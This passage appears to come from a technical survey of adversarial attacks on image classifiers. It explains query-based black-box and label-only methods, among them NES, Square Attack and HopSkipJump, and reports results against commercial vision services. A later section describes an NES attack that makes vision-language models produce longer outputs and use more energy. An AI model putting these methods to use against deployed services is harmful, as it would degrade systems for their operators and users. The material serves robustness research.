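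Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. Momentum and Adam are much less common. This pattern supports choosing the step size independently of the gradient's length and shrinking it over time, but doesn't prove that either feature causes the attacks' success, because they differ in many other ways. Auto-PGD's high scores show that a fixed-budget attack with a search over $\varepsilon$ can match attacks designed to minimise the norm.

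The implementation can matter more than the algorithm. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the popular ART library scored 26%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, an implementation of Auto-PGD that used the DLR loss scored 97%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%, so this difference probably comes from the first step. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistently strong attacks and advise testers to check an implementation before trusting it. The benchmark's developers include designers of σ-zero and DDN, so an independent repetition would be useful.

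AttackBench ranks attacks, while *RobustBench* ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its public leaderboard covers more than 120 evaluations and also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model, especially if AutoAttack seems to have overestimated that model's robustness. A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but developers can tune their models to withstand those particular attacks.

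Durgule asked whether the path of an attack reveals anything that the final accuracy does not. His normally trained network typically gave a wrong answer after the first PGD update, so repetition mattered mainly against the two networks trained to resist attacks. The average losses of those two rose similarly over 20 steps, to 0.388 and 0.440. He concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two networks' robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. But he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect the curves to be similar. To test the claim fairly, he would need curves recorded at 0.2.

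## Working from the scores a model returns

Many classifiers run behind an online service that returns scores but keeps the parameters private. An attacker then has to estimate sensitivities from queries, which become the main cost of the attack. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted that the image-recognition service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

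The attacker also needs a loss that can be computed from scores. Carlini and Wagner's loss is a difference of logits, which the service hides, but the softmax denominator cancels when the attacker takes logarithms:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$$

In the toy classifier, the scores at the starting point are 0.599 for A and 0.401 for B, and the difference of their logarithms is 0.40, which is $s$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built the loss in *ZOO* from log-scores in this way because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the total score, which swamps the other classes. Because of the cancellation, their loss is the same as the logit difference, as long as the service doesn't round the small scores to zero.

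### One feature at a time

Changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the feature, as with $x_1$ in the toy classifier, is the method of finite differences. The size of the change, $h$, is the probe size, and the probe can go in one direction or in both:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x)}{h} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

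Here $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for all the others. With $d$ features, the one-sided version takes $d+1$ queries, because every feature shares the query at $x$. The two-sided version takes $2d$, but its error shrinks with $h^2$ instead of $h$. The true sensitivity of the toy classifier's score for A to $x_1$ is 0.961. With $h=0.1$, the one-sided estimate is 0.913 and the two-sided estimate is 0.950. With $h=0.01$, they are 0.957 and 0.961.

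If $h$ is very small, the change in the score may be too small to see. Suppose the service rounds its scores to two decimals. A one-sided probe of 0.01 on $x_1$ moves A's score from 0.60 to 0.61 and gives a usable estimate of 1. A probe of 0.001 leaves the score at 0.60, so $x_1$ appears to have no effect. The less sensitive $x_4$ appears to have no effect even at 0.01. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, therefore treat the probe size as a setting to tune. Chen and colleagues used $h=0.0001$, about one thirty-ninth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so their attack assumes a model that accepts finer inputs than ordinary image files can store.

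The larger obstacle is cost. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so one full two-sided estimate of the gradient takes 301,056 queries. At Clarifai's price, each estimate would cost more than $700, and an iterative attack needs many. An attacker with access to the model can get the same information from one forward and one backward pass.

Chen and colleagues got around this by estimating only part of the gradient before each update. Their attack, ZOO (zeroth order optimisation, which uses a function's values without its derivatives), picks 128 features at random, measures each with two queries, changes those 128, then picks another batch. Each update therefore takes 256 queries, whereas a full two-sided gradient for the 299 × 299 photographs they attacked would take 536,406. Also measuring the loss at $x$ gives second derivatives with almost no extra queries. They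 tried using these to set the length of each change, but Adam worked faster.

Choosing features at random wastes queries on unimportant ones, so ZOO also narrows the choice. The attacker can begin with a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarge it to cover the photograph. This leaves far fewer sensitivities to measure but rules out fine patterns, so the attack may fail. When the loss stops falling, the attacker moves to a 64 × 64 perturbation and samples features more often in regions where the perturbation has grown large. In one attack on a picture of a bagel, the coarse search failed, but the attacker could still use its perturbation to choose where to sample next.

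Chen and colleagues report that ZOO is as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though slower. *Prior Convictions* reports that attacking an ImageNet classifier with ZOO takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Probing every feature at once

An attacker can also change all the features together, in a random direction $u$, and measure the slope of the loss along that direction. For a small probe size $\sigma$, the slope is approximately $g\cdot u$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying the slope by $u$ turns it into a rough estimate of every sensitivity, and averaging over $k$ directions improves it:

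$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_j)-L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\,u_j$$

If each entry of $u_j$ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the errors average out as $k$ grows and $\hat g$ approaches $g$, apart from a small error due to the curvature of the loss.

For the toy classifier's $s$, a probe along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 finds a slope of (4 − 3 + 2 + 1)/2 = 2, so the estimate is 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 = (1, 1, 1, 1). The sign for $x_2$ is wrong. A sign step based on this estimate lowers $s$ by $4\varepsilon$, compared with $10\varepsilon$ for the true gradient. Three more probes, each perpendicular to the others, repair the estimate. The directions in this example all have length 1, so the attacker can simply add up the results:

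| Probe direction | Slope | Sum of estimates so far | A sign step lowers $s$ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4ε |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 4 | (3, −1, 3, −1) | 8ε |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | −1 | (2.5, −1.5, 3.5, −0.5) | 8ε |
| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | 3 | (4, −3, 2, 1) | 10ε |

Recovering the exact gradient took four slopes, or eight queries, the same as measuring one feature at a time. Independent random directions do worse, because they overlap. With the normal distribution above, the estimate for feature $i$ has variance

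$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2 + g_i^2}{k}$$

For $x_4$, whose sensitivity is 1, the estimate from a single pair of queries has a standard deviation of 5.6. Reducing that to 0.5 would take 124 pairs. Random directions are therefore a bad way to get an accurate gradient, but they give a useful one with far fewer pairs than accuracy requires.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this method under the name natural evolution strategies (NES). NES has a slightly different goal, which is to raise the average loss over random points around $x$. The gradient of that average is the expected value of $L(x+\sigma u)\,u/\sigma$, so unpaired probes would work in principle. But if the loss is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.001, each unpaired probe adds 600 times a random number to every sensitivity. Probing in both directions along $u$ cancels this term. Because of the averaging, a larger $\sigma$ gives the gradient of a smoother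 version of the loss, which can remove small bumps but may hide the local slope.

They estimated each gradient from 50 queries with $\sigma=0.001$ and used it to take sign steps in projected gradient descent. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 images, each with a random target class and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The attack reached the target on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates. They claim that the method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO, which measures perturbations in L2.

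### Why a poor estimate is enough

Fifty queries give 25 slopes, but the image has 268,203 features. An estimate from so few random directions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01. If all the sensitivities have the same magnitude $m$, the variance formula implies that about 50.4% of the estimated signs are right.

That is only slightly better than chance, but a sign step adds up the advantage over all the features. On average it raises the loss by about $2{,}000\,\varepsilon m$, while random signs would typically change it by about $500\,\varepsilon m$ in either direction. Using the same 50 queries to measure 25 individual features would give correct signs for those 25 and no information about the rest, so the step would gain only $25\,\varepsilon m$. Under L2, on the same assumptions, both methods gain about $5\,\varepsilon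 m$.

Rounding also affects random directions less, because a probe that changes all 268,203 features typically moves the loss about 500 times as far as one that changes a single feature by the same amount.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a share of the features, either the most sensitive ones or a random selection, and gave every other feature a random sign. Then they took a single sign step with $\varepsilon=0.05$. Keeping the correct signs for a random 20% of the features was enough to make the classifier get more than 60% of the images wrong.

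The 20% excludes random signs that were right by chance. About half of them were, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. In the linear approximation, the random signs cancel on average and the step raises the loss by a fifth of the maximum. The 60% success figure counts all images misclassified after the step, so it may include some that the classifier already got wrong. Even so, the result supports the idea that a full sign step often has far more effect than it needs. An iterative attack can work with even less accurate estimates, because each round is another chance to raise the loss.

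### When the service returns only some scores

A targeted attack can't measure the target's score if the service reports only its top few classes and the target isn't among them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of the target class. Their attack moves the picture as far towards the original image as it can while keeping the target on the list, then uses NES to raise the target's score again, and repeats the two steps. With only the top class and its score visible, it succeeded on 93.6% of the images within the same budget of 0.05, but the median number of queries rose to 49,624.

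They also ran it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with confidence values that did not add up to 1. The attack began with a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like the original image of a group of skiers, with each pixel value within 0.1 of the original. The service labelled this picture "dog" with 91% confidence. Only one image was tested, so the result shows that such an attack was possible in 2018 but not how often it would succeed.

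### Using earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

Each slope gives one equation about the gradient $g$, stating that the product of $g$ with a known direction equals a known number. With 25 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. The least-squares method picks the shortest of them. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES gives almost the same result when queries are scarce, and that least squares is the best possible estimate in a precise statistical sense. But the proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

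In practice the attacker already knows quite a lot about the gradient. Gradients at successive steps of an NES attack on ImageNet had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last gradient is a good first guess at the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar sensitivities. Dividing the gradient into square tiles and replacing the values in each tile with their average gave a vector that still pointed in roughly the same direction. Tiles of 10 × 10 pixels would cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 2,700.

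Their attack keeps a running guess at the gradient, $v$, and updates it in the manner of a bandit problem, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action taken. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ and tilt the guess slightly towards it and slightly away from it.
2. Query the model a short distance from the current image along each of the two tilted guesses.
3. Shift $v$ towards $u$ if the first query gave the higher loss, and away from $u$ if the second did, in proportion to the difference.
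4. Move the image one step using the new $v$, apply the budget, and keep $v$ for the next round.

Since $v$ is common to both queries, its effect nearly cancels, and the difference between their results measures the slope along $u$, as in NES. NES discards its estimate after every step of the image, but the bandit method adds up slopes from many rounds, much as the table above does for the toy classifier, so it can move the image after every two queries. The attacker can also use the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing $v$ at a lower resolution and enlarging it for each query.

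Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries for each. The query averages cover only successful attacks:

| Method | L∞ queries | L∞ failures | L2 queries | L2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, earlier gradients only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, neighbouring pixels as well | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

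The averages understate the improvement, because the better methods also succeed on harder images, which take more queries. On the images that NES could fool, the full bandit method averaged 703 queries under L∞ and 999 under L2. The paper's text claims that the method failed six times less often than NES under L∞ and three times less often under L2, but the failure rates in the table give factors of 4.8 and 2.2.

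How much an old gradient helps depends on the model. The similarity of 0.9 comes from an ordinary ImageNet network. Durgule measured 0.20 at the first step on one of his networks trained to resist attacks, though he used larger steps. On that network, a guess carried over from the previous round would soon be out of date.

More recent work accounts for uncertainty in the estimate. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to the losses observed so far. This statistical model gives a range of plausible values for the loss and, through it, for each entry of the gradient. The method first queries a few points chosen to narrow the range for the gradient, then chooses a direction. These steps closely resemble the two steps of Papernot and colleagues, although *GRAPE* is a general method for any function that takes substantial time or resources to evaluate.

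GRAPE chooses the direction in which the loss is expected to fall most if that direction does lead downhill. An earlier method took the direction most likely to lead downhill. Suppose one direction has an estimated slope of −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of leading downhill, but the expected downward slopes if they do are 2.05 and 0.21, so GRAPE prefers the first. A direction with an estimated slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 would score 2.39 and beat them both, although it is as likely to lead uphill as down. Suwandi and Yin regard this preference for uncertain directions as useful exploration, and narrowing the range first limits it. They report an average speedup of 5.4 times over other methods on black-box attacks.

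### Proposing a change and keeping it if it works

The attacks so far use small probes to choose a larger step, while a random search tries the step itself. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes both approaches. If $J$ is a loss that the attacker wants to lower, both begin by comparing $J(x+\mu u)$ with $J(x)$ for a random change $\mu u$. The estimator divides the difference by $\mu$ and multiplies it by $u$ to get an approximate gradient. The search replaces $x$ with $x+\mu u$ if the loss has fallen, and otherwise keeps $x$.

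The search discards the size of the difference, but it accepts only moves that have already worked. A gradient estimate instead predicts the effect of a move that the attacker has not yet tried, and the prediction can fail if the loss curves. The search's changes are also large enough to show up in rounded scores. Since the attacker already knows the loss at the current point, each proposal takes only one query.

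In SimBA, a very simple search that Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker fixes a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 and a step size $\varepsilon$, then picks directions at random without repeating any. As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) explains, the attacker first adds the step and subtracts it only if adding fails to lower the correct class's score. Each direction therefore takes one or two queries.

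Suppose the attacker uses a step of 0.1 on the toy classifier and happens to pick $x_3$ and then $x_1$. Raising $x_3$ raises the score for A, so the attacker lowers $x_3$ instead, and $s$ falls to 0.2. Raising $x_1$ also fails to lower $s$, but lowering $x_1$ brings $s$ to −0.2 and changes the answer to B. The attack took four queries after the initial query on $x$. Its perturbation, (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), has an L2 length of 0.141, about twice the minimum.

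The L2 length is easy to control because the directions are perpendicular and never repeat. After $T$ steps, as *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets out,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 \le T\varepsilon^2$$

But every accepted step uses the same amount of this length, whether it lowers the score a lot or hardly at all. SimBA can't favor sensitive features because it chooses which ones to try at random.

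That luck depends heavily on the choice of directions. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Another version uses low-frequency cosine patterns, broad waves of light and dark across the whole image, because earlier work had found that random low-frequency noise is more likely to cause mistakes. *DP-TRAE* (2025) similarly changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together to save queries.

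Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) tries changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that lower the loss. In its L∞ version, each colour channel of a patch moves to the top or bottom of its permitted range, and the patches shrink as the search continues. SignHunter (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) is closer to gradient estimation because it searches for the gradient's signs, but not its magnitudes.

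*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes BruSLeAttack, which is for attackers who may change only a few pixels. The attacker fixes a synthetic image in advance and copies some of its pixels into the original. The synthetic image supplies the colours, so the attacker only has to choose which pixels to copy. The attack records how earlier changes turned out and uses Bayesian statistics to favour pixels that seem to help.

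### Do the proposals replace the first step?

Whether SimBA, a random search, estimates sensitivity is mostly a question of terminology. Trying a feature in both directions and seeing which lowers the score is a finite difference with a large $h$ and without the magnitude. *DP-TRAE* also compares SimBA to finite differences, but distinguishes them because SimBA uses the outcome immediately and never builds a gradient.

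Square Attack relies on neighbouring pixels tending to have similar sensitivities, which SimBA's single-pixel version does not use. Suppose every pixel in a 10 × 10 patch has a sensitivity of magnitude $m$ in one colour channel, and a proposal changes all the pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. If the sensitivities also share a sign, the loss changes by $100\,\varepsilon m$. If their signs are independent, most of the changes cancel and the loss typically changes by only $10\,\varepsilon m$. A patch of a single colour is therefore a good proposal. Tiles help the bandit method for the same reason, but there they reduce the number of sensitivities it estimates, while Square Attack uses the similarity to choose the shape of its changes.

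But this knowledge is about images in general. It doesn't show whether a patch in the top left corner matters to this classifier for this photograph, or whether the patch should become lighter or darker. The attacker learns that only from the scores, by accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time. Together, the patterns and the queries supply what the first step would. BruSLeAttack goes further by keeping a record from round to round of which pixels have helped, which serves as a crude sensitivity estimate.

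*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed in white-box tests of whole-pixel changes that using the model's real sensitivities is not always the better way to choose a perturbation, even when the attacker has them. The linear approximation works better for small changes under L2 or L∞, so the case for estimating the gradient is stronger for those attacks.

### Estimation and search on the same model

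Javeri and colleagues compared attacks of both kinds as part of a test of a defence that alters the returned scores. The results without any defence serve as a direct comparison. They attacked a ResNet-18 network with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, untargeted, and stopped each attack after 1,000 queries. The L∞ budget was 0.05 and the L2 budget 1. Again, the averages cover only successful attacks:

| Attack | Norm | Success | Average queries |
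|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | L∞ | 98.03% | 186 |
| Square Attack | L∞ | 99.38% | 112 |
| SignHunter | L∞ | 98.97% | 230 |
| Bandit | L2 | 82.68% | 546 |
| Square Attack | L2 | 87.76% | 466 |
| BruSLeAttack | L0 | 79.78% | 235 |

All of these attacks need fewer queries than measuring every feature would. One full two-sided gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, and Square Attack typically finished under L∞ in less than a fiftieth of that.

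Under L∞, Bandit and Square Attack differ in success by about 13 images in 1,000, which is too few to conclude much from. The difference in queries is more informative. Bandit used about 202 queries per image and Square Attack about 118, if each failure counts as the full 1,000.

The gap was wider on ImageNet with the same L∞ budget. Against a ResNet-50, Bandit succeeded on 87.05% of the images with an average of 252 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% with an average of 134. Counting failures in the same way raises the averages to about 349 queries per image for Bandit and 139 for Square Attack. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, Bandit succeeded on 76.46% and Square Attack on 97.90%.

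In these tests, the search beat the estimate under both norms. This is only limited evidence about search and estimation in general, because the two attacks also differ in their settings and in how they exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. SignHunter, which also works with whole sets of signs and no gradient magnitudes, needed more queries than Bandit under L∞. The cap of 1,000 queries also favours attacks that make quick progress. In the earlier tests by Ilyas and colleagues, Bandit's successful L∞ attacks took 1,117 queries on average, so a cap of 1,000 would have stopped many of them early.

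### Slowing down a vision-language model

Gradient estimates work for any number the attacker can compute from a model's output, including some that backpropagation can't handle. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used NES against vision-language models, which produce text from images, to make them write longer captions and so use more time and energy. The captions also became less accurate, but that was a side effect.

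These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stop when they produce a special end token. The attack increases a weighted sum of three quantities. The first is the length of the caption. The second falls as the end token becomes more probable, with most of the weight on the last positions. The third rises as the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each position become more equal, which makes the text less predictable. Each round draws five random directions, queries the model with the picture shifted both ways along each, and moves the picture along the estimated gradient within an L2 limit. An attack of 500 rounds uses 5,000 queries per picture.

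Wang and colleagues used a probe size of 0.1, a hundred times as large as in the NES attack on Inception v3. A large probe makes sense here because the length changes only in whole tokens, so a tiny change to the picture would usually leave the length the same.

On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the NES attack lengthened captions by an average of 82.08% over four models, including 128.47% for an open version of Flamingo and 51.96% for Florence. For Flamingo, it also increased response time by 105.56% and energy use by 115.19%. An existing white-box attack, which has full access to the models, lengthened captions by 122.39% on Flamingo and by 125.10% on BLIP, compared with 71.95% for the NES attack on BLIP. However, the white-box attack ran for only 50 rounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries would be a problem wherever a service limits requests.

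The researchers assumed that a commercial service would return the token probabilities, but they tested only models that anyone can download. If a service returned only the text, an attacker could not measure two of the three quantities. The attacker could still measure the length, and targeting length alone made Flamingo's captions 63.74% longer.

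## Working from labels alone

As the toy classifier showed, small changes to the original input all leave the label unchanged. Chen and Gu note in *RayS* (2020) that an attacker who sees only labels can get useful information only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the label.

Most label-only attacks therefore work backwards. They start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and then shrink the perturbation:

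1. Find a misclassified input. For an untargeted attack, mix random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted one, take a picture of the target class.
2. Bisect the line between that input and the original to find a point on the boundary.
3. Query points around the boundary point, and use the answers to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, into the misclassified region.
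5. Go back to line 2 with the new input.

### One round on the toy classifier

Suppose the attacker knows that the model labels (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as B. The original input has $x_1$ = 0.5, so the boundary lies between $x_1$ = 0 and $x_1$ = 0.5. The attacker tries the midpoint, 0.25, and gets B, then tries 0.375 and gets B again, then tries 0.4375 and gets A. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.0005 around the true value of 0.4.

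At (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), $s$ is zero, so even a very short probe shows whether $s$ rises or falls. The attacker counts A as +1 and B as −1, multiplies each probe direction by its answer, and adds up the results:

| Probe direction | Slope, if scores were visible | Label | Sum from labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 2 | A | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 4 | A | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
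| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | −1 | B | (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | 3 | A | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

Scores would recover the weights (4, −3, 2, 1) exactly. Labels alone give an estimate of (1, −1, 1, 1), because a probe with a slope of 4 counts the same as one with a slope of 2. The estimate has all four signs right, and its cosine similarity with the true direction is 0.91.

The perturbation is now 0.1 long. The attacker steps the same distance against the estimate, to (0.35, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45), and runs a binary search along the line back to the original. This finds a boundary point 0.077 from the original, close to the L2 minimum of 0.073. Under L∞, the attacker moves every feature by 0.1, then searches for the smallest limit, shared by all features, on the size of the changes that still gives B. The result is 0.04 per feature, which is the exact minimum because the best L∞ step depends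 only on the signs.

Losing the sizes of the slopes does little harm in large images too. With many random directions and a nearly flat boundary, the loss multiplies the cosine similarity by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, which the attacker can make up for with 57% more probes. Finding the boundary and returning to it after every step adds more queries than this.

### The Boundary Attack

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced what they describe as the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. Lowd and Meek's earlier label-only method was for linear classifiers.

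The Boundary Attack skips the third line of the procedure and follows a random walk. In each round it moves the current image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack moves the image slightly towards the original and checks again. It keeps the new image if the model is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

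The attack adjusts the length of the sideways move according to how often such moves succeed. If the boundary is nearly flat over that distance, about half of the random moves should stay on the misclassified side. A much lower rate means the boundary curves too much for a move of that length, so the attack shortens the move. The step towards the original also shrinks if it fails too often, and the attack has converged once this step reaches zero.

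On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the walk's perturbations had a median squared L2 size less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and about a third larger than DeepFool's. But the walk took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only needs a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

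They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. The attacks used only the name that the service ranked first. Per colour value, most of the perturbations were 100 to 300 times as large as the best ones on ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

A rejected move in the Boundary Attack takes a query and leaves the attacker where they were, though the answer does show which side of the boundary the tested point is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put these answers to use. Their estimate of the perpendicular is the calculation in the table above, with $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1:

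$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $x_t$ is the current boundary point, $\delta$ is the probe length, and $\phi$ is −1 if the answer counts as a success for the attacker and +1 otherwise. (The original formula has the signs the other way round, so that the estimate points into the misclassified region.)

The probe length $\delta$ can be too long or too short. With long probes, the curvature of the boundary causes an error in the average direction, which Chen and colleagues prove disappears as $\delta$ shrinks. But bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so very short probes would all fall on the same side of it. This problem is worse with many features, because a random direction is then almost parallel to the boundary. In an image with $d$ colour values, a probe of length $\delta$ typically moves only $\delta/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary.

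For L2, HopSkipJump sets $\delta$ to the current perturbation's length divided by $d$, and bisects until the remaining error is that length divided by $d^{3/2}$, which is just small enough. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the bisection takes about 26 queries. If the perturbation has length 10, each probe changes a colour value by about 0.0000002. This is far less than an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so an attacker whose target accepts only 8-bit images would need longer probes.

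If the point is slightly off the boundary, one answer will be more common than the other, which adds noise to the estimate. HopSkipJump reduces this noise by subtracting the average answer from every $\phi$. This correction is meant for large random batches. The four probes in the toy example all raise $x_1$, so subtracting their average answer would remove $x_1$ from the estimate.

The attack uses $100\sqrt t$ probes in round $t$. It then moves along the estimated perpendicular, starting with a step equal to the perturbation's length divided by $\sqrt t$ and halving the step until the model misclassifies the result. Finally, it bisects back towards the original input. If the estimates are exact and the boundary is smooth, the perturbation gradually becomes perpendicular to the boundary, as it must be at the nearest boundary point. However, the attack may instead reach a point that is nearest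 only among its neighbours, where the perturbation is also perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues compared the attack with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, an earlier method that searches over directions. These are the median L2 distances on a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet images:

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
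| Opt | untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt | targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84 corresponds to a typical change of 0.002 per colour value, about half an 8-bit step. Targeted attacks are much slower, partly because they start from an unrelated picture of the target class and may get stuck in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached chosen targets at an average distance of 0.96, which targeted HopSkipJump could not match within 25,000 queries.

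The procedure also relies on the classifier giving consistent answers, since one wrong label can send the bisection into the wrong half of the interval. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts it to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

### Searching for the closest direction

An attacker can instead minimise the distance to the boundary. For a direction $\theta$ of length 1, let $r(\theta)$ be the distance from the original to the first misclassified point along it. In the toy classifier, $r$ is 0.1 for the direction (−1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.073 for the best direction. Although the label changes abruptly, $r$ usually changes smoothly with $\theta$, and the attacker can measure it by bisection. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still uses this formulation.

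Opt estimates the slopes of $r$ by finite differences, as a score-based attack does with the loss. But each value of $r$ requires a separate bisection, so one image could need 20,000 queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Sign-OPT* that a single query shows whether a new direction is better. The attacker moves the old distance along the new direction and checks the label. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary must be closer in the new direction.

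For example, tilting the toy direction (−1, 0, 0, 0) towards a higher $x_2$ gives (−1, 0.5, 0, 0). At a distance of 0.1 in this new direction, $s$ is −0.09, so the label is B and the tilt helps. Tilting the other way gives the label A. Sign-OPT tries many random tilts, typically 200, adds them up with a plus or minus sign according to their labels, and uses the sum to update $\theta$. Then it bisects once to update the distance.

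Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than Opt. In their comparison with HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT started slightly more slowly and ended with a slightly better solution. They also prove a bound on the remaining slope of $r$ after $T$ rounds with $Q$ tilts each, which grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T} + \frac{d}{\sqrt Q}$$

The second term does not shrink, however long the attack runs. With 150,528 colour values and 200 tilts, it is over 10,000, so the bound does little to explain why the attack works on photographs.

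RayS, an attack by Chen and Gu, is designed for the L∞ norm, where the best single step moves every feature by the same amount. It therefore considers only directions made of +1s and −1s, and it estimates no slopes. It flips the signs in one block of features at a time, starting with the whole image, then halves, then quarters and so on. After each flip, it queries the model once at the shortest distance found so far. If the model still classifies the image correctly, RayS rejects the flip without further queries. Otherwise, it bisects to find the new, shorter distance.

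On the toy classifier, RayS starts with the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which never leads to B. Flipping all four signs puts the boundary at 0.10 per feature. Flipping either half back fails the one-query check, and so does flipping $x_1$. Flipping $x_2$ gives (−1, 1, −1, −1) and reduces the distance to 0.04. Flipping $x_3$ or $x_4$ then fails too, so the attack has found the minimum with seven checks and two bisections. In general, Chen and Gu prove only that, with enough queries, the simplest version, which flips one feature at a time, ends at a direction that no single flip would improve.

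*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of the remaining bisections by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, the attacker knows that direction is better without locating either boundary. The attack reduces the distance only if both succeed, to find out which is better.

### A better starting direction

RayS and ADBA both start with all signs positive, regardless of the image or model. DPAttack, introduced in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), bases its first direction on the image. It divides the image into small blocks and measures how strongly each frequency, from broad shading to fine detail, varies between blocks. It then generates random noise with the same mixture of frequencies and keeps only the signs. On a ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction,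 compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 for RayS's.

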